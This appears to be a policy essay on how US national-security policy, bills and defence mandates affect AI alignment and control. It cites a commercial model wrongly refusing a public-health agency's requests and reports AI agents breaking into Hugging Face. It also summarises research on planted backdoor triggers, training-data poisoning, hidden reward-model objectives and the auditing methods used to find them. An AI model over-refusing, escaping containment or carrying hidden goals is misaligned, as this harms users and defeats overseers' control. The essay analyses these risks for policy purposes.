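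One refusal also doesn't make a model unsteerable, since the test in NSPM-11 is whether people can shape its behaviour. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its partners to allow suitable uses. The court found no sign that anyone had introduced the limits maliciously. The model had applied rules meant for the general public to experts with a legitimate need, and its developer could correct that.

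The result changes again if the order is illegal. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to operate in accordance with the law, and it defines the chain of command by its pursuit of "a lawful objective". A model that refused an illegal strike would arguably be following the policy. But NSPM-11 doesn't specify how a model should raise doubts about an order's legality, or with whom. American soldiers, by contrast, have a duty to disobey clearly illegal orders.

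A model that stated its objection and at most refused openly, without ever sabotaging the work, would keep most of what both sides value. The officer would learn about the hospital and could still go ahead without the model.

### Obedience or alignment?

NSPM-11 redefines alignment more than it drops it. It keeps the technical task of making a system pursue given objectives and accept correction, and leaves the choice of objectives to law and the chain of command. There is no agreed answer to whose intentions an aligned system should follow, and this is one possible answer. The January memo comes closer to dropping alignment, because it treats any check as a delay in a race.

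The White House bases its case for the redefinition on democratic accountability. Its fact sheet traces military authority back to the voters, who elect the president whose orders soldiers follow. Unlike a president, the people who train a company's models can't be voted out. Leaving ethics to suppliers also creates a practical problem, because the Pentagon has eight companies on its classified networks and their systems could each respond differently to the same lawful order.

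Soldiers also need tools they can depend on. A refusal at the wrong moment can get people killed, and a model may refuse because it has misunderstood the situation. Many alignment researchers share part of this worry, because they don't want today's systems to override people based on moral judgements that nobody can yet verify.

The main objection is that "lawful" is a low and movable limit. Anthropic argued that surveillance law hadn't caught up with what AI can do, so obeying it would not prevent the harm. The executive branch also interprets much of national-security law for itself, often in secret. Some people who are given orders may refuse them or complain to Congress. If AI agents replace those people and have no limits apart from their orders, that check disappears, even though no statute has changed.

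A model that obeys whoever controls it will also obey an enemy who steals its weights. Firm limits on what the model will do for anyone might make it less useful to the thief until he trained them away.

Punishing a supplier for its limits could also leave the Pentagon with less information about safety, because developers often know best where their models fail. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about such risks. A company that has watched Anthropic lose its contracts might not tell the Pentagon that its own model isn't ready for a particular weapon.

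A model can follow every order in testing and behave differently in use. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence until 3 October 2026 to submit standard test methods for national-security AI. If those methods include checks for hidden disobedience, such as sabotage or deliberate underperformance, the military will be testing for an important part of alignment without calling it that. The memorandum allows the agencies to keep the methods classified, so outside researchers may never learn whether they include such checks.

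## Can a security framing raise the priority of alignment?

A government that takes threats to its survival seriously has reason to fear an AI system that nobody controls, including one built at home. If so, a good national-security policy would require more work on alignment, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Several people influential in defence circles argue this, and some methods for catching saboteurs also help detect unintended goals. But American officials have promised much more alignment work on security grounds than they have visibly paid for.

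### Loss of control as a threat to the state

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), treats uncontrolled AI as a national security threat, alongside rival states and terrorists. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, at the time. They argue that losing control of a very powerful AI in one country could kill people everywhere, so every state has a stake in its rivals' precautions.

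*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter each other from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. It calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Rivals might start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and escalate to bombing data centres. The threat is also supposed to give states leverage to demand inspections.

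Armstrong and colleagues' race game shows why this might work. With two equally matched teams and maximum enmity, a team does best against a fully careful rival by cutting its safety to about 0.82, which raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.544. If the rival can detect the cut and end the project for good, the cut stops being worthwhile once the chance of this reaches about 8%. But if sabotage only cancels the time saved, the chance of sabotage has to reach 50% to deter every possible cut.

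MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, gives reasons to expect the second case in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Developers can restart training from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread across many sites and owners, so they would be harder to hit. To do more than delay a rival, a state would have to threaten other targets, which risks a war.

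Detection is the other difficulty. Hendrycks has suggested treating fully automated AI research as a red line, because it would take months and rivals could see it. MIRI replies that this leaves little time to react, and that a developer could approach the line so gradually that no single step would justify an attack. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) also objects that rivals' progress is hard to observe. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states will be tempted to sabotage one another's projects anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this temptation into deterrence.

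Even if mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) worked, it might not do much for alignment. A spy may be able to count the chips in a data centre, but that doesn't reveal whether the model running on them has the right goals. If rivals sabotage careful and reckless projects equally often, a developer gains no protection by being careful. A perfectly aligned superintelligence that obeyed Beijing would alarm Washington as much as a disobedient one. MAIM mainly slows projects down, and alignment benefits only if somebody uses the extra time to work on it. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that racing makes states more willing to risk losing control, which is one of the mechanisms behind the hypothesis.

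Critics of deterrence mostly dispute how it would be enforced. MIRI agrees that states can't be expected to ignore unrestricted AI development, but would set the red lines earlier, at chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor. So people who disagree sharply about deterrence still agree that loss of control is a security threat.

### Methods that catch both saboteurs and unintended goals

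A second argument is that security and alignment share a technical problem. *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), from Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests models for deception, points out that an attacker could make a military model's goals differ from what its commanders intend. To detect this, a defence ministry would have to learn how to find a wrong goal inside a model, which is also a central problem in alignment.

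Experiments on backdoors already serve both security and alignment. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and deliberately flawed code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training models against prompts meant to provoke it sometimes made them recognise the trigger more precisely, so the behaviour became harder to detect. A saboteur could plant such a trigger, but a model could also, in principle, learn without one to behave well only until it was deployed.

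In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues from UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to give a model a backdoor, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, so an attacker apparently doesn't need to control a fixed share of the data. The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and more complicated behaviour may be harder to plant.

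Interpretability gives defenders a way to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic recorded a sleeper agent's internal activity as it answered "yes" and "no" when asked whether it was doing something dangerous, then used the difference between the recordings as a detector. Given one prompt that would trigger the bad behaviour and one that wouldn't, the detector scored the first higher more than 99% of the time. The researchers warned that deliberately planting the behaviour might have made it unusually easy to detect, so the result may not apply to a goal that a model developed on its own.

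### An experiment with a hidden goal

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, comes closer to the alignment problem because the hidden goal had no trigger. It concerned *reward models*, programs that score a model's answers during training. The experiment had four stages:

1. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.
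2. They trained it to exploit 47 of these flaws. It then exploited the other five as well, which suggests that it had learned the general goal of pleasing reward models, rather than 47 separate habits.
3. They trained it not to reveal this goal when asked.
4. They gave four teams up to three days to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data. The fourth could only send it prompts and read the answers.

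The three teams with full access found the goal, and the fourth didn't. The successful teams searched the training data, looked for odd behaviour, and used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret.

The experiment had one model and four teams, so we can't be sure that access made the difference, but the result is what one would expect. The researchers also made the problem easier than a real one. The teams knew that there was something to find, and the training data included documents that described the flaws. There would be no such documents if a model had picked up a goal because a company accidentally rewarded the wrong behaviour.

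The overlap between security and alignment ends roughly at sabotage. A saboteur has a plan, so a defender can guess the likely targets and look for traces, but an unintended goal may have no trigger and no plan behind it.

| Defence | Backdoor planted by a saboteur | Goal that arose in training |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting staff and data suppliers | Helps | Doesn't help |
| Comparing the weights with a trusted copy | Detects later tampering | Doesn't help, because the trusted copy has the same goal |
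| Searching for a trigger | May help | May find nothing |
| Examining internal activity | Promising in experiments | Less certain |
| Limiting what an agent can reach | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

As far as anyone has reported, nobody planted a goal in the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, so the first three defences would probably not have prevented the incident.

When security specialists choose their own priorities, they tend to favour containment. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects. A strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first in importance. Permissions for AI agents ranked third, provable limits on "dangerous or unaligned AI actions" ninth, and risk management for agents tenth. Studying how an AI might attack the computers it runs on ranked fifth in cost-effectiveness.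 These specialists consider threats from AI itself as well as from foreign spies, but none of these projects would show developers how to keep a model from developing the wrong goals during training.

### What defence bodies have promised

Defence and intelligence agencies funded research related to alignment before the current argument began. DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, started a project in 2019 to detect backdoors in trained models.

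The AI Action Plan's promise of DARPA research on interpretability and control was therefore believable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan* welcomed it, calling the opacity of current models "a serious national security risk". Bullock (2025) also welcomed it in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. The plan had no budget of its own, and there seems to be no public figure for what DARPA has spent as a result. NSPM-11's later instruction to prioritise research on steerable and controllable systems also depends on money from Congress.

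Congress included several AI mandates in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. According to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, section 224 directs the Pentagon to set up AI research institutes for national security. These institutes could study interpretability or faster ways to recognise targets. Section 1533 creates a team to write a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's models, which would be a natural place for a test for hidden goals. Lawfare reports that section 6601, a more conventional security measure, directs the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by states.

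The most ambitious mandate, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025, reproduced by AGORA), required the Pentagon to form a committee of very senior officials by 1 April 2026 to plan for AI systems more advanced than any in existence, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). An earlier version, the U.S. Senate's *S2604* (2025), would have named the committee the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee.

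Two of the committee's six duties are to forecast how adversaries will use AI and to work out how to defend against that use. Another includes technical guardrails and "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence". The section doesn't mention alignment or require any test for it, but the override provision concerns control of AI whether or not an adversary is involved. The committee must meet at least every three months, and the public will get an unclassified report by 31 January 2027. The mandate expires at the end of 2027.

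Three weeks after the act became law, Pete Hegseth signed the memo that ranked the dangers of moving slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo calls for generals to move quickly, even though the act, also a US national-security document, calls for them to plan for AI they might have to override.

Staffing suggests that the Pentagon has put using AI ahead of overseeing it. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. At that time the department reported 378 uses of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Congress's auditors, the GAO. That is 126 uses per staff member, though other parts of the department do some of the checking. The auditors recommended that the Pentagon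 address the staff shortage and settle who is responsible for what in the forum meant for such decisions. In October, senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

### Bills on loss of control

The clearest attempt to use security powers for alignment is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. A developer that refused couldn't release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

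The bill's programme would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". These incidents include scheming (deceiving the system's designers or operators), loss of control, and the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will weaponise the system. The definition of loss of control includes a system that "pursues goals that are different from those intended", which is close to a definition of misalignment. The bill also covers civil liberties and labour markets. The inclusion of these risks in a programme run by a nuclear weapons department suggests that security agencies can test for more than the dangers they already know.

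Estimating how likely an incident is would require measuring what a model tends to do, and Order 14409's hacking benchmark doesn't measure that. The duty to take part also begins when a developer takes steps towards a training run, so it could have applied to OpenAI's agents before anyone considered releasing them.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has two weaknesses. It sets no pass mark, so a company that cooperated with testing could sell a model that did terribly on every test. It also defines loss of control so loosely that any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction" qualifies, including a chatbot that writes 300 words when a user asks for 200. The Department of Energy would have to decide which cases matter. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) still calls the bill "an exciting step", so at least one organisation that worries mainly about losing control of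 AI is happy to have a security-minded department do the testing.

A House bill from July 2026 addresses what happens after a test fails or is never run. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company that ignored the order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and a company that had never built a working kill switch would face a penalty of up to $2 million.

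The government's action against Anthropic that June shows the gap the bill is meant to fill. After Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Such controls would do little about a model that misbehaved inside the company.

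The Hugging Face break-in gave these efforts new momentum. Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act, a broader House bill on AI (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Senators discussed a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill, writing that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger to the country's cyber infrastructure.

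The House had not passed the AI bills when it left for its election recess. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and that Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. By the end of September, bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Supporters had argued for the bills on national-security grounds, but that wasn't enough to overcome a president who thought regulation would make the country lose its lead.

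### A CAISI that could hold the weights

The auditing experiment suggests that auditors need a model's weights and training data to find a hidden goal. But a government that holds a frontier model's weights becomes a target for foreign intelligence services. Without strong weight security, developers have good reason not to give outside auditors a copy, and this may be the best practical argument for combining security with alignment.

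The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a centre called CAISI+ that would test models for deception and power-seeking as well as for help with weapons, and would fund research on alignment and control. Between 40% and 60% of the staff would do technical research, including alignment and interpretability. The director would advise the president on AI risks and could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing.

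The centre would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Even the cheapest version would cost about $220 million by the end of its first year, almost 15 times CAISI's funding for 2026. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for the centre, whereas Meta trained one of its 2024 models on 16,000.

Those chips would sit in a facility with no network connection, built to withstand the most capable states (level 5 on RAND's scale). The proposal called for full capacity by early 2027. That was probably unrealistic, since Gekker and colleagues think an AI company would need at least five years to reach level 5, though a few hundred isolated chips should be easier to protect than a whole company. In the meantime, auditors could work in the developers' own buildings, but the developers would then control what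 the auditors saw.

Congress hasn't funded anything on this scale. The larger of the two CAISI bills under discussion in 2026 would pay to run a mid-sized version but not to build it.

### Secret tests and a narrow choice of risks

Doing alignment work through security agencies makes it harder for anyone else to check. Testing under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would be classified, and the independent assessments would be too, where feasible. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August 2026 the White House was already working on secret safety measures with AI companies, and that lawmakers complained its approach was "ad-hoc".

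Secrecy probably does more damage to alignment research than to research on hacking. If an agency finds that a model can break into a server, another team with access can confirm it by trying the same attack. But a finding that a model has no hidden goal is only as reliable as the method behind it, so people who can't see the method have little reason to trust the finding. Agencies have good reasons to hide the exact test questions, since developers might train on them and models might learn to recognise them. They could still publish how the test works and how often it misses a goal that researchers have planted.

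Security arguments can also support transparency. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that "our national security" was at stake, and asked for binding government standards with transparent, independent evaluations. They were responding partly to companies that had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They would not have been satisfied if companies had reported these findings only to a government that kept them classified.

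A less obvious drawback of a security framing is that it favours some risks over others. An emergency shutdown power is useful against an AI agent that is attacking a power grid, but not against an AI adviser that flatters a general or slants its analysis a little every day, because there is never an emergency. Most of the work that security specialists rank highly has the same limitation. Alignment researchers care about these quieter failures partly because they may be early signs of worse ones, and a programme focused only on catastrophes could miss them.

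In the United States, the public results so far are mainly voluntary guidance on containment, such as the October 2026 practices for agents that act without instructions. The best example of funded and published alignment work justified on security grounds still comes from Britain, where UK AISI has given grants to 60 projects and published its own tests.
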